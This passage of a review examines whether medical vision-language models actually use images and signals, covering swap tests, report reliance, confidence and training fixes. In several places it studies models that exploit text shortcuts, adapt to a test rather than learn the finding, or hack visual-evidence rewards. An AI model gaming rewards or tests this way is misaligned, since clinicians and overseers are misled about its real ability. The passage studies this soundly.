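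In another *ELF* experiment, the researchers trained only the language model and left the layer that converts the signal into tokens untrained. The model did slightly better, at 59.15%, and the paper concludes that performance depends mainly on the language model. The ECG still reaches the language model through the untrained layer, and a language model can learn to use an arbitrary encoding of the signal as long as the encoding stays the same. The result therefore doesn't show that performance depends mainly on the text.

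*ECG-LLM* reports a weaker check, because it describes the model's answers without scoring them. With no ECG, the model output a request for the trace, and with random noise, its answers stopped making clinical sense. Both are good signs, but the model may still answer from the text when the input looks normal.

Other results in the same paper are much better evidence. The model received 5,442 ECGs with yes-or-no questions about 11 findings, and the correct answers came from heart ultrasound. It detected 74.8% of the patients with a thickened heart wall. The published rates imply that it also answered correctly for roughly 95% of those without one, for a balanced accuracy of about 85%, far above the 50% possible from the text alone. For leakage of the pulmonary valve, its accuracy was 99.2% but its balanced accuracy was only about 52%, because just 0.4% of the patients had the condition and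 the model missed nearly all of them.

### Other time series

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, tested four systems on 2,600 questions about data from energy, finance, industry, health and other fields. Besides removal, noise, zeros and swaps, they used two replacements designed for sequences. Shuffling puts a series' values in random order, and flattening replaces every value with the average. Shuffling an ECG would keep its range of voltages but destroy its waves and intervals, so it could show whether a model needs more than the signal's overall amplitude.

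When the series was removed, each of the four systems gave the same answer every time it was asked whether the series contained an anomaly. Three always answered "normal" and scored 45.6%. The fourth, ChatTS, always answered "anomalous", which was the more common correct answer, and scored 54.4%.

On questions about patterns, ChatTS scored 59.9% with the series and 59.2% without it, but 30.5% of its answers changed. Accuracy stayed nearly the same because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

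The study also shows how much the choice of answer key matters after a swap. For 133 questions that compare two series, Chen and colleagues could calculate the correct answer for the substitute data, and it differed from the original answer for 67 of them. On those 67, a system called TimeOmni-1 gave the new correct answer 42 times and the old one 16 times. Over all 133, it was right 38% of the time by the original answers but 58% by the new ones, so much of its apparent failure was a correct response to the new data.

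Some of the remaining errors came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the data. In one example, TimeOmni-1 correctly measured the ranges of two series as 14 and about 7.29, then concluded that the second was larger. A replacement test that records only the final answer can't distinguish this kind of error from a failure to read the numbers. The study doesn't report results for its health questions separately, so it provides only indirect evidence about medical signals.

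### Brain and sleep recordings

*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo et al., 2024) examined models meant to produce text from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Earlier evaluations had often given a model the correct preceding words as it predicted the next one, so it could produce much of the sentence from ordinary knowledge of language. Jo and colleagues found that models could perform about as well on pure noise as on real EEG.

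That result is more conclusive than a drop in accuracy on noise would have been, because a model that performs equally well on noise can't be getting its score from the brain recording.

Decoding text is a different task from diagnosis, however, and replacement tests provide little evidence about models that answer clinical questions about EEG, such as whether a recording shows a seizure. The evidence on sleep is also thin. *PulseLM* includes 258,897 pulse segments labeled for disordered breathing during sleep. All four language models paired with Papagei scored 61.0% on them, probably by giving a constant answer, and the four paired with PulsePPG scored lower, between 54.1% and 58.4%.

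The PulsePPG models scored lower than a constant answer would, but this doesn't prove that they ignored the pulse, and their balanced accuracy might still be above 50%. The ten-second segments may also be too short, since a single pause in breathing can last longer than that. Opposite-label and same-label swaps on longer recordings would be a better test.

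## Whether an unchanged answer is a fault

In most of the tests so far, the model received little text besides the question. In a hospital, a radiograph often comes with a clinical history or a radiologist's report. A tester might keep a report that rules out a pneumothorax but swap the radiograph for one that shows a pneumothorax. If the model still answers "No" when asked about a pneumothorax, it may have ignored the radiograph, or it may have given more weight to the radiologist's report than to its own, weaker reading.

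Trusting the expert's report can be the better policy. Suppose reports are right in 95% of cases, the model alone reads two thirds of radiographs correctly, and their errors are unrelated. In 300 cases, the model's reading will conflict with 95 of the 285 correct reports and 10 of the 15 wrong ones. Following the report would be right in 95 of those 105 conflicts. A model that always followed the report would never change its answer when the radiograph was swapped, yet it would be much more accurate on ordinary cases than one that followed its own reading.

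The counterargument is that a hospital gains little from a model that repeats the report. Reports can also be wrong or out of date, and the image would reveal this.

### The same cases with and without a report

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues swapped radiographs mainly to measure how much a report reduces a model's response to the image. They put 14 yes-or-no questions to MedGemma-27B about each of 3,199 cases from MIMIC-CXR. Thirteen named a finding, and one asked whether the radiograph showed any acute finding. The model answered each question with the original radiograph and with its replacement, which usually came from the same patient. It did this first with the original report in the prompt and then without it, giving 44,786 pairs of answers in each condition.

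The model's answer changed in 4.26% of pairs with the report and in 20.94% without it, a difference of 16.7 points (95% interval 15.6 to 17.7). Three models from two other families showed differences of 13.1 to 20.9 points on questions about six of the findings.

According to the labels, a perfect reader would change its answer in 20.9% of pairs, and the model's rate without the report is close to this only by coincidence. In an earlier run with a slightly different prompt and no report, the model changed its answer in 14.9% of the pairs where the label changed and 17.7% of those where it didn't. Another model, LLaVA-NeXT, changed 25.2% of its answers without the report, but its balanced accuracy on the replacement radiographs was only 49.7%. Many of the changes that a report prevents are therefore not correct readings.

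Some of the changed answers seem to reflect the images. The researchers ran a separate image classifier, which never receives a report, on both radiographs. Without the report, MedGemma changed 37.4% of its answers where the classifier predicted that the finding had appeared or disappeared, compared with 12.1% where it predicted no change. With the report, the rates were 7.2% and 4.4%. The classifier performs poorly on several findings, so these figures are only a rough guide.

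The researchers edited the reports and asked the model one question per case, usually about a finding that the original report listed as present. The model changed 1.4% of its answers with the full report, 10.3% with no report, and 11.6% when only the sentences about the finding were deleted. It therefore relied mainly on the sentences that contained the answer, which is sensible. But when the researchers reversed the meaning of those sentences, only 4.3% of its answers still agreed with the original label, even though it was given the original radiograph.

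### Why the labels can't show that the report misled the model

The next table compares the model's scores on the original cases when it received different inputs, using the original prompt.

| What the model received | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report and question | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| Report, radiograph and question | 71.7% | 83.4% | 60.1% |
| Radiograph and question | 66.5% | 93.7% | 39.4% |
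| Question only | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

Adding the radiograph to the report lowered balanced accuracy by 5.3 points, because the model answered "Yes" more often and a larger share of those answers were wrong. These scores pool all 14 questions, so a model scores higher by answering "No" more often about rare findings. Scoring each question separately and averaging the results lowers the score for the radiograph alone to 57.6%, but the report alone (77.0%) still scores higher than the report with the radiograph (71.9%).

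The labels can't show that the radiograph misled the model or that the model should have followed the report more closely, because software extracted the labels from the same reports the model was given. If a radiologist overlooked a small pleural effusion, the label is "absent", so a model would score better by copying the report than by correctly detecting the effusion. Because the score measures agreement with the report, it can't be used to find cases where the report was wrong.

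The labels can't show that following the report was a mistake either. Each replacement radiograph is labeled from its own report, which the model never receives. Two reports can differ because the patient's condition changed or because one radiologist didn't mention a finding that was still there. The study counts unmentioned findings as absent, and excluding them would leave only 6,997 of the 44,786 pairs.

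Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues repeated the analysis with labels a radiologist had assigned by hand. In the 800 pairs where these labels differed, the model changed 3.1% of its answers when it had the report and 12.5% when it didn't. This rules out the labeling software as the explanation, but the radiologist had read the reports, not the images. The researchers acknowledge that deferring to an accurate report may be rational.

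Even an outdated report may be about as good a guide as the model's own reading of the image. The published counts imply that applying the original report's labels to the replacement radiographs would give a balanced accuracy of about 68%. MedGemma scored 66.6% on those radiographs without a report. A model that combined the two sources well should score higher than either alone.

### When the text is wrong by design

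Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) take a stricter position in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*. They treat the image as the primary evidence, so its label is the correct answer whenever image and text conflict. They asked eight models whether each of 1,000 radiographs, half of them normal, was abnormal. They then replaced either the radiograph or the accompanying text with that of a patient with the opposite label.

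Swapping the radiograph barely changed GPT-5's accuracy against the original label, from 83% to 82%. Swapping the text lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 83% to 18% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. Both models also scored 83% from the text alone, so if they used only the text, they would be expected to score 17% after the text swap. On this task, they behaved almost as if they had received no image, although they could classify 67% and 68% of the radiographs correctly from the image alone. MedGemma-4B fell from 76% to 28% after the text swap, somewhat less than its text-only score of 81% would predict, so the image had some influence on its answers.

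These effects are large, but they don't establish that the models relied on the wrong source. Every swapped text was deliberately wrong, unlike most hospital records. The labels again come from reports, and the paper calls the accompanying text a report in some places and a clinical history in others. If the models received the reports, they had the text the labels came from.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence of a fault. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five other reports to the prompt, such as a knee X-ray or brain MRI report. The added reports were normal if the chest radiograph was abnormal, and vice versa. With all five, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 79% to 66% and MedGemma-1.5's from 85% to 71%, while GPT-5's fell by only 2 percentage points. A normal knee X-ray should not change a diagnosis of pleural effusion, though one of the five reports was a contradictory earlier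 chest X-ray, which could reasonably affect the answer.

### Warning the model about the report

A model that relies on reports for good reasons should rely on them less after a warning. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested this in the version with one question per case. They told MedGemma-27B that the report might be wrong or might not describe the image, and instructed it to answer from the image. With this warning, the model changed 1.50% of its answers when the radiograph changed, compared with 1.22% without the warning. The 95% interval for the difference includes zero (−0.13 to 0.74 points). Without the report, the rate was 18.26%. Where the swap changed the label, only 8.5% of the answers given with the warning fit the new radiograph.

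Describing the report as one from an earlier study had little more effect, changing 1.72% of answers. Restrepo and colleagues also told their models to prioritize the image and found no meaningful difference.

Offering "Uncertain" as a third answer didn't reveal the conflict either. MedGemma never chose it without the report, and with the report it did so in 1.5% of cases, about equally often whether or not the radiograph belonged to the report.

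This is better evidence of a fault than the low flip rate, because the model didn't change its behavior despite the warning. But following the warning might not have made it more accurate, since its balanced accuracy on these questions from the radiograph alone was 47.9%, no better than chance. The useful response would have been to report the conflict or decline to answer.

### What a yes-or-no flip misses

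An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues measured this with the log-odds of "yes":

margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

A margin of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. Raising it by 0.5 moves the probability of "yes" from 50% to 62%, or from 95% to 97%. With the report present, the margin moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of pairs, but the answer flipped in only 4.7%. The margin moved by an average of 0.69 with the report and 2.31 without it, so the report weakened the radiograph's influence but did not remove it.

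Whether a shift flips the answer depends heavily on the model's original margin. With the report present, 15.1% of answers flipped in the quarter of pairs with original margins closest to zero, compared with 0.15% in the quarter with the largest margins.

A shift in the margin also doesn't prove that the model read the finding. The margin moved by more than 0.5 in 33.0% of the pairs whose label stayed the same. When the label changed, the margin moved in the right direction 57.9% of the time with the report and 65.4% without it.

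The flip rate depends on the prompt and on how the tester extracts the answer. The first version of the experiment compared the probabilities of the lowercase words "yes" and "no" at the start of the response. MedGemma is much more likely to produce the capitalized words, and the lowercase ones had an average probability below 1 in 10,000. The researchers later added an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" and scored what the model wrote.

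| First in the prompt | Answer instruction | Readout | Flips with report | Flips without report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiograph | No | Lowercase words | 4.70% | 17.07% |
| Text | No | Lowercase words | 4.91% | 12.75% |
| Radiograph | Yes | Lowercase words | 4.64% | 20.72% |
| Radiograph | Yes | Written answer | 4.26% | 20.94% |

Including the report reduces flips in every row, by 7.8 to 16.7 points. The order of the prompt matters even more for individual findings, where putting the text first changed the flip rate without a report by between −21.7 and +14.3 points. In the version with one question per case and no answer instruction, the rate without a report was 10.3% for the lowercase words and 17.4% when the researchers added up all the common spellings of each answer. Two testers could therefore get quite different flip rates from the same model and radiographs.

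The average also hides two findings for which the report has the opposite effect. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model changed 11.0% of its written answers with the report and 1.4% without it. For atelectasis, the rates were 6.8% and 4.6%. Without a report, the model answered "Yes" to nearly every question about either finding, so those unchanged answers came from a default and had no report to justify them.

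### Confidence without the right image

The benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used have no expert reports, so reliance on a radiologist's report can't explain why answers stay the same. They recorded each model's accuracy and its confidence, which is the larger of its probabilities for "yes" and "no". These are the averages over the 21 pairings of model and dataset.

| Input | Accuracy | Confidence |
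|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2% | 87.1% |
| Text only | 54.4% | 79.0% |
| Black image | 54.0% | 79.4% |
| Random swap | 56.0% | 90.1% |

After a random image swap, accuracy fell by about 20 points while confidence rose by 3. Wu and colleagues use the term "stable wrongness" for wrong answers that remain confident and repeatable without the right image. However, a confident "No" may be reasonable when a question about a liver lesion is paired with a chest X-ray, and "yes" answers did become less common after the swap, which makes the rise in confidence less alarming.

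The text-only row is more worrying. The models were right 54% of the time, so their confidence should have averaged about 54%, but it averaged 79%. Because the text-only input contains no image, a replacement image could not have justified that confidence.

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, found a similar problem with the confidence that models state in words. They asked four open models to rate breast density and to choose a standard category for the overall findings. The models' stated confidence did not fall when the researchers replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank image, or removed it.

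They also added "None of the above" as an option, so that a model could reject the question when there was no mammogram to assess. A tester has to compare how often the model chooses it with and without a real mammogram. Qwen2-VL-7B chose it for 62.8% of the category questions in one collection even with the real mammogram, so choosing it often doesn't show that a model has noticed missing evidence. None of the four models did better on the category questions than always giving the most common answer would, so they may have had little ability to read the mammograms.

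### Measuring how far the support moves

Wu and colleagues turned changes in probability into a score for detecting wrong answers, called Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity (CAS). It compares the real image with four replacements: no image, a black image, noise and a blurred copy. Its most useful component is the change in the margin between the model's original answer and the opposite one. Their formula can be rearranged as

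margin(image) = log p(original answer | image) − log p(opposite answer | image)

margin shift = margin(replacement) − margin(real image).

A model might answer "Yes" to each of two questions with a probability of 95%, a margin of 2.94. Without the image, the probability falls to 60% for the first question and 94% for the second, so the margins shift by −2.54 and −0.19. Neither answer changes, but the image contributed much more to the first.

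CAS combines nine numbers for each question. They summarize the margin shifts, the changes in the original answer's log-probability, the probability that remains after replacement, and the share of replacements under which the answer stays the same. A logistic regression converts them into a risk of error:

risk = σ(β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β₉z₉).

Here the z values are the nine numbers on a common scale, σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the weights β come from training on answers already marked right or wrong. Wu and colleagues trained on four fifths of the questions and tested on the remaining fifth, changing which fifth they held out until they had tested on every question.

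The score's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.736, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best scores from a family of methods based largely on repeated sampling averaged 0.586. The paper emphasizes this 0.15 lead, but the lead over the best alternative was 0.12, because P(True), a baseline that uses the model's own estimate that its answer is true, reached 0.616. The improvement was also uneven, and for MedGemma-4B the 95% interval for the gain over the sampling methods included zero on all three datasets.

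Used alone, the margin shift component had an AUROC of 0.711, while the share of unchanged answers had an AUROC of 0.538, close to chance. In the fifth of questions with the highest risk scores, 43.9% of the original answers were wrong, and 51.0% of answers stayed the same after replacement. In the fifth with the lowest scores, 6.1% were wrong, and 61.3% stayed the same. Unchanged answers were therefore more common where the model was right more often, which makes sense if the text and the image often support the same correct answer.

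It is less certain that CAS detects errors by measuring image use. The margin shift includes the margin with the real image, a form of ordinary confidence. When that margin is large, it can shrink more, and the model may also be right more often. Wu and colleagues don't report how well the real-image margin detects errors by itself. Comparing it with CAS would show how much the replacements add, without running the models again.

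### Confidence and the marked region

When Lotfinia and colleagues covered the region that radiologists had marked, the answers that changed tended to be the less confident ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if confidence came from the visible evidence. It happened in Qwen3-VL-32B, the vision-only reference and the other two systems that use the image. Gemma-4-26B had given an average probability of 97.9% to the correct answers that changed and 99.7% to those that didn't. For MedGemma-1.5-4B, the averages were 95.0% and 99.7%. The researchers didn't test these differences statistically.

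A tester who trusted only the most confident answers would therefore tend to select those that stay the same when the marked region is hidden. Such answers aren't necessarily shortcuts, since less certain answers are easier to reverse and a confident model may have found evidence elsewhere in the radiograph. Average confidence in wrong answers was also high, ranging from 80.7% to 98.0% depending on the system.

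Confidence that a model states in words has done no better on brain MRI. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) reports that six models' stated confidence in their wrong answers averaged between 82% and 97%. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) looked for a confidence threshold above which a hospital could accept a model's answers about tumors. Even after seeing the results on one standard collection, they found no threshold that kept any model's error rate at or below 5%. In four models, confidence differed more between the two possible answers than between right and wrong ones. High confidence may therefore mainly reflect which answer the model gave.

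### When an unchanged answer is dangerous

An unchanged answer is a clear error when the new image requires a different answer and the model has no other good evidence for the old one. The model may have used a text shortcut, given a default answer or misread the image, but the patient gets the wrong answer in each case. High confidence makes the error more dangerous because a doctor has less reason to check the answer. An unchanged answer is not an error when the correct answer stays the same, as in a same-label swap.

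When the prompt contains a reliable, current report, an unchanged answer can be harmless or make the model useless, depending on the model's job. A model that answers a doctor's questions about a finished report should normally follow the report. A model that a hospital uses as a second reader, to catch what the radiologist missed, has to be able to disagree with it. MedGemma-27B would be a poor second reader in this setup, since it followed about 96% of the reports whose key sentences the researchers had reversed.

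Old reports carry a similar risk because a patient's condition can change within hours. In 188 of the pairs, the report in the prompt listed no findings, but the replacement radiograph came from a later study whose report listed at least one. When asked whether the radiograph showed any acute finding, MedGemma still gave the old report's answer in 82.4% of these pairs. Some of those answers may have been correct, because the question asked only about acute disease of the heart or lungs, while the labels also count a new pacemaker or an old fracture as a finding.

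Radiologists would have to read the images without the reports to establish how often such answers are wrong. Testers could then give the model a mix of accurate reports and reports with known errors, and count how many wrong reports it corrects and how many accurate ones it overrules. If 5% of reports are wrong, a model that corrects all of them still adds more errors than it fixes if it overrules more than about 1 in 19 of the accurate ones.

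## Whether a model trained to pass the test uses its input

One remedy for a model that keeps its answer when the image changes is to train it on changed images, but this makes the test harder to interpret because the model can learn to detect the replacement instead of the finding. For example, if the training images include colonoscopy pictures from which an editing program has erased a polyp, the model may learn what a polyp looks like, or it may learn that an oddly smooth patch means "absent". Either would give it a high score on other images from the same program, but only learning what a polyp looks like would help it find polyps in patients.

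Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't ensure that it uses its input. Zafar and colleagues found that such training could raise a model's accuracy while making it change fewer answers when its input was replaced. Later projects have therefore included replaced inputs in the training.

### CORAL's reward for changing the answer

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* introduces CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with replacement images called hard negatives. A program built 5,778 training pairs by finding, for each original, the most similar image with a different recorded answer. During training, the model answers the question with both images and receives

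reward = C + 0.5 × D,

where C is 1 if its answer for the original image is correct, D is 1 if its two answers differ, and each is otherwise 0. A correct answer that changes earns 1.5, a correct answer that stays the same earns 1, and a wrong answer that changes earns 0.5.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the second answer is correct for the hard negative, so it can favor a model that changes its answers arbitrarily. On yes-or-no questions with equally common answers, a model that always answers "Yes" gets an average reward of 0.5. A model that answers at random also averages 0.5 for accuracy, but its two answers differ half the time, which raises its average reward to 0.75.

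Some hard negatives may not require a different answer. The published rule compares the answers recorded for the two images but doesn't require them to be answers to the same question. If the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" is "Yes" for one X-ray, its hard negative could be an X-ray with the answer "No" to a question about fractures, even if that X-ray also shows an enlarged heart.

The researchers tested CORAL on 100 questions from each of the four benchmarks Zafar and colleagues used. They planned six conditions: the real image, a grey image, the real image cut into patches and reassembled in random order, no image, a hard negative, and a copy damaged by noise, blur, compression or partial covering. The table shows the averages for the first four.

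| Score | Base model | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy, grey image | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, rearranged patches | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Answers unchanged by rearranging | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Wrong with real image, right with rearranged patches | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Accuracy rose by nearly 7 points with the real image (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5), but it also rose by 7.5 points with a grey image, so the gain doesn't show that the model uses images better. Accuracy rose even more with no image, although some of that increase may be because CORAL gives short answers while the base model writes out its reasoning.

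Rearranging the patches lowered accuracy by 12.8 points for the base model and 16.5 for CORAL, but the interval for the difference between these drops includes zero. CORAL also kept far more of its answers than the base model did, the opposite of what its reward encourages. The paper acknowledges that this is unfavorable and calls the method an "incomplete corrective".

It puts more weight on the last row, which it treats as a measure of visual hallucination. A model that never changed its answer would score a perfect 0% there, so part of the improvement may come from CORAL changing fewer answers. It is mildly encouraging that 79% of CORAL's changes between right and wrong went from right to wrong when the patches were rearranged, compared with 66% for the base model.

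Three of the four benchmarks also supplied training images. On the fourth, VQA-RAD, accuracy rose by 6 points, with an interval from −6 to 18. The main results omit CORAL's answers on hard negatives, so they don't show whether it learned to respond to the kind of replacement used in its training.

Gurram and colleagues tried a similar idea. They trained a model to change its answer when the original image was replaced with the most similar lesion-free image from another patient. In a single run, this training didn't improve the model's evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) on images edited with an unfamiliar tool (change −0.028, interval −0.073 to 0.017).

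*SIVA-RL* (2026) describes a more selective method. Training teaches the model to treat the original and altered images differently if the alteration makes its results much worse, and to answer both alike if the results barely change. This avoids rewarding the model for responding to every alteration, but it could reinforce a text shortcut, because a model that answers from the question alone does equally well with an altered image. The paper doesn't treat its gains on medical questions as proof that the model uses the image, and it recommends checking whether such gains persist with text alone, with blank images and with controls for leaked clues.

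### Training on erased lesions

Gurram and colleagues trained their model mainly on the kinds of image that their test contains. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, and left its image encoder unchanged. The first stage of training used 16,000 original, edited, lesion-free and deliberately degraded images. The second used the model's own highest-scoring answers, and the third mixed in ordinary medical questions.

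The resulting model, MedScope-4B, answered 84.9% of the lesion images correctly, reported 9.6% of the erased lesions, and had an ESG of 0.758. The base model reported 42.0% of the erased lesions and had an ESG of 0.338. No commercial model had an ESG above 0.470.

The edited images caused most of the improvement. Over three runs of the first stage, ESG averaged 0.741 with them and 0.279 without them. Using extra lesion-free images instead, to match the share of "absent" answers, gave 0.215, so training on more "absent" answers was not enough to produce the improvement.

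### Checks for edit detection

A model trained only on erasures seems to learn partly to detect edits. Gurram and colleagues trained such a model, then used TELEA, an older inpainting method absent from its training, to edit areas away from the lesions. The model reported 43.2% of 125 lesions as absent when they were still there, though it would have missed some of them without any edit. Adding control edits to the training cut this rate to 16.0%.

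The finished MedScope-4B was also tested with two editing tools that weren't used in its training. Tissue transplant blends tissue from elsewhere in the same image over the lesion. The table gives the ESG on 125 cases.

| Editing tool | In MedScope-4B's training | MedScope-4B | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMa | Yes | 0.752 | 0.536 |
| Tissue transplant | Yes | 0.720 | 0.488 |
| TELEA | No | 0.664 | 0.560 |
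| Stable Diffusion | No | 0.640 | 0.392 |

Simply recognizing LaMa's traces can't explain why MedScope-4B kept a lead with the unfamiliar tools. But these tools weren't a completely fresh test, because the researchers added tissue transplant to the training after seeing results with all four tools. An earlier version trained only on LaMa edits had scored 0.536 with TELEA, no better than Gemini 4 Argon.

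The edit-site control, which edits a ring around an intact lesion, was less conclusive. On 112 lesions that both models had found in the original images, a first-stage version of MedScope-4B wrongly reported 12.5% absent after a TELEA ring edit and 8.9% after an edit elsewhere. The base model's rates were 6.2% and 4.5%. Training roughly doubled the errors after both kinds of edit, but the experiment was too small to show whether it made the model especially sensitive to edits around the lesion. Chest X-rays accounted for 12 of the trained model's 14 errors after ring edits.

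On the 111 low-visibility erasures, the ones hardest for a trained detector to spot, MedScope-4B's ESG was 0.640, compared with 0.370 for Gemini 4 Argon. MedScope-4B reported 16.2% of these erased lesions and 2.8% of the other 108. As with the commercial models, either editing traces or parts of the lesion left in the image could explain the difference.

The specialists' readings suggest that MedScope-4B answers "absent" somewhat too often. It found 59 of the 66 lesions they confirmed and reported only 1 of the 20 they accepted as erased. But it reported only 3 of the 16 erased lesions that a specialist could still see. If visible evidence did remain in those images, the model was wrong to answer "absent" for most of these 16 lesions.

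MedScope-4B's tendency to answer "absent" for plain grey images also suggests that its training was too specific. The base model had responded with a request for a better image 81.4% of the time, and MedScope-4B did so for all 170 degraded test copies, which resembled its training examples.

### Missed lesions on new data

The drawback of the training was clearest on an external set of 316 cases from four other collections, on which the researchers had not run any model before they finished MedScope-4B. The model reported only 8.3% of the erased lesions, but it was correct on just 47.6% of the images that showed a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its ESG fell to 0.393, slightly below Gemini's 0.435. MedScope-4B therefore reported few erased lesions partly because it reported lesions less often in general.

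The worst failure was on pneumothorax. MedScope-4B answered "absent" for all 48 X-rays that showed one, while Gemini 4 Argon found 30. The first training stage included only four pneumothorax images, and "absent" was correct for 80% of the questions that named the condition. When the researchers asked "Is there an abnormality?" about 42 of those 48 X-rays, MedScope-4B answered "Yes" to 35. It may not have detected the condition, since it also answered "Yes" to 28 of 48 X-rays without a pneumothorax. But the word "pneumothorax" in the question seems to have been enough to make it answer "absent".

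A model with a high ESG had apparently learned a new shortcut based on the question text. The main test couldn't detect this because none of its pneumothorax images came with a question that named the condition. A later version, trained on X-rays from 150 more patients with pneumothorax and 150 without, found 53 of 100 new cases, while MedScope-4B had found none of them.

### Unedited pairs from the same patient

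For a test without any editing, Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos recorded at four centers. Each pair had one frame with a polyp and one without, usually less than a minute apart in the same video, and the question was always "Is there a polyp in this image?" They calculated

natural ESG = share of polyp-free frames denied − share of polyp frames denied.

As with the ordinary ESG, a referral counts as a denial and a constant answer scores 0.

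MedScope-4B scored 0.95 on edited colonoscopy images but 0.243 on video frames, the same as its base model. The video frames were harder for other models too, and many of the polyps were small, but Gemini 4 Argon fell only from 0.69 to 0.466.

The result depends slightly on how the tester counts requests for a better image. MedScope-4B reported a polyp in 2 of the polyp-free frames, compared with 15 for its base. But it requested a better image for 12 other polyp-free frames, and these requests don't count as denials. It reported slightly fewer real polyps than its base, 36 compared with 40. Judged only by explicit reports of a polyp, it did somewhat better than its base, with a gap of 33 points between frames with and without polyps instead of 24.

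After this disappointing result, the researchers designed MedScope-4B-N, adding about 3,600 unedited colonoscopy frames and 3,000 unedited chest X-rays to the last stage of training. The table includes a second set of 116 pairs from a hospital that supplied no training images. For the four-center pairs, each MedScope-4B-N answer comes from a copy of the model trained without the video the pair came from.

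| Model | Polyps found, four centers | Natural ESG, four centers | Polyps found, new hospital | Natural ESG, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (base) | 38.8% | 0.243 | 40.5% | 0.362 |
| MedScope-4B | 37.9% | 0.243 | 45.7% | 0.422 |
| MedScope-4B-N | 64.1% | 0.534 | 62.1% | 0.612 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.0% | 0.466 | 71.6% | 0.526 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.9% | 0.447 | 62.9% | 0.466 |
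| GPT-6 Astra | 64.1% | 0.320 | 55.2% | 0.302 |

At the new hospital, MedScope-4B-N clearly beat MedScope-4B, but its lead over Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance (interval −0.017 to 0.190). Two more training runs each scored 0.578.

Frames from the same video can also differ in lighting, angle or bowel preparation, so a high natural ESG might reflect something other than the polyp. The models' location boxes make that less likely. MedScope-4B-N reported 72 of the polyps at the new hospital and placed its box correctly for 66 of them.

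On the fresh external set, MedScope-4B-N was correct on 60.7% of lesion images, up from 47.6%, but it also reported 22.0% of the erased lesions, up from 8.3%. Part of the second increase came from pneumothorax X-rays, where erasure may leave the condition visible, so some of the additional reports may be correct.

### Real improvement or adaptation to the test

Gurram and colleagues separated the effects of the two kinds of image by training first-stage models with each kind alone, with both, and with neither.

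| Training images | ESG, edited test images | Natural ESG, four centers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.279 | 0.214 |
| Edited only | 0.735 | 0.223 |
| Unedited pairs only | 0.260 | 0.563 |
| Both | 0.744 | 0.505 |

The 0.279 is the average of three runs, and the other figures come from one run each. Each kind of training raised the score on its own test but barely raised the other score. A model could therefore become much better at telling unedited frames with polyps from those without, while still reporting 68.0% of erased lesions.

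This is strong evidence that MedScope-4B mostly adapted to the test. Its answers depended largely on whether the lesion was still there, so it wasn't merely detecting edits, but what it learned didn't carry over to ordinary colonoscopy frames. Gurram and colleagues suggest that erasing the lesion from a familiar scene discourages the model from answering based on the scene, but gives it no new example of a lesion. The results fit this explanation, since training on edited images without unedited pairs raised the share of polyp-free frames where the model correctly reported no polyp from 68.9% to 86.4%, but lowered the share of polyps it found from 52.4% to 35.9%.

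MedScope-4B-N's gain on polyps looks real because it also appeared at a new hospital, where there were no edits to detect. The gain came from the unedited training images, since adding edited ones brought no measurable benefit on the four-center pairs.

Rewarding a model for seeming to inspect the image can make the model worse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewards for visual evidence can introduce new shortcuts if they rely on unreliable keyword matching. Gurram and colleagues rewarded one model for zooming in on the lesion, or on the place where it had been, before answering. On 38 unedited pairs, the model found 84.2% of the polyps but correctly reported no polyp in only 42.1% of the polyp-free frames. Its natural ESG was 0.263, compared with 0.579 after the same training without the zoom reward.

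Unedited pairs from a new hospital are the best of these tests for separating real improvement from adaptation to the test. Detecting edits doesn't help a model on these pairs, and neither does always answering "absent". The pairs should also cover findings that were rare in training, since a colonoscopy test would not have revealed MedScope-4B's failure on pneumothorax. A comparable test for CORAL would use same-label and opposite-label swaps from a collection it wasn't trained on, to check whether it had only learned to change its answer whenever the image changed.

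Outside colonoscopy, Gurram and colleagues tested the models on 183 pairs of follow-up chest X-rays, and MedScope-4B did beat its base model, scoring 0.169 against 0.071 (interval for the difference 0.022 to 0.175). This is some evidence of a real improvement, but software extracted the labels from reports, and the training set may have included X-rays from some of the same patients.
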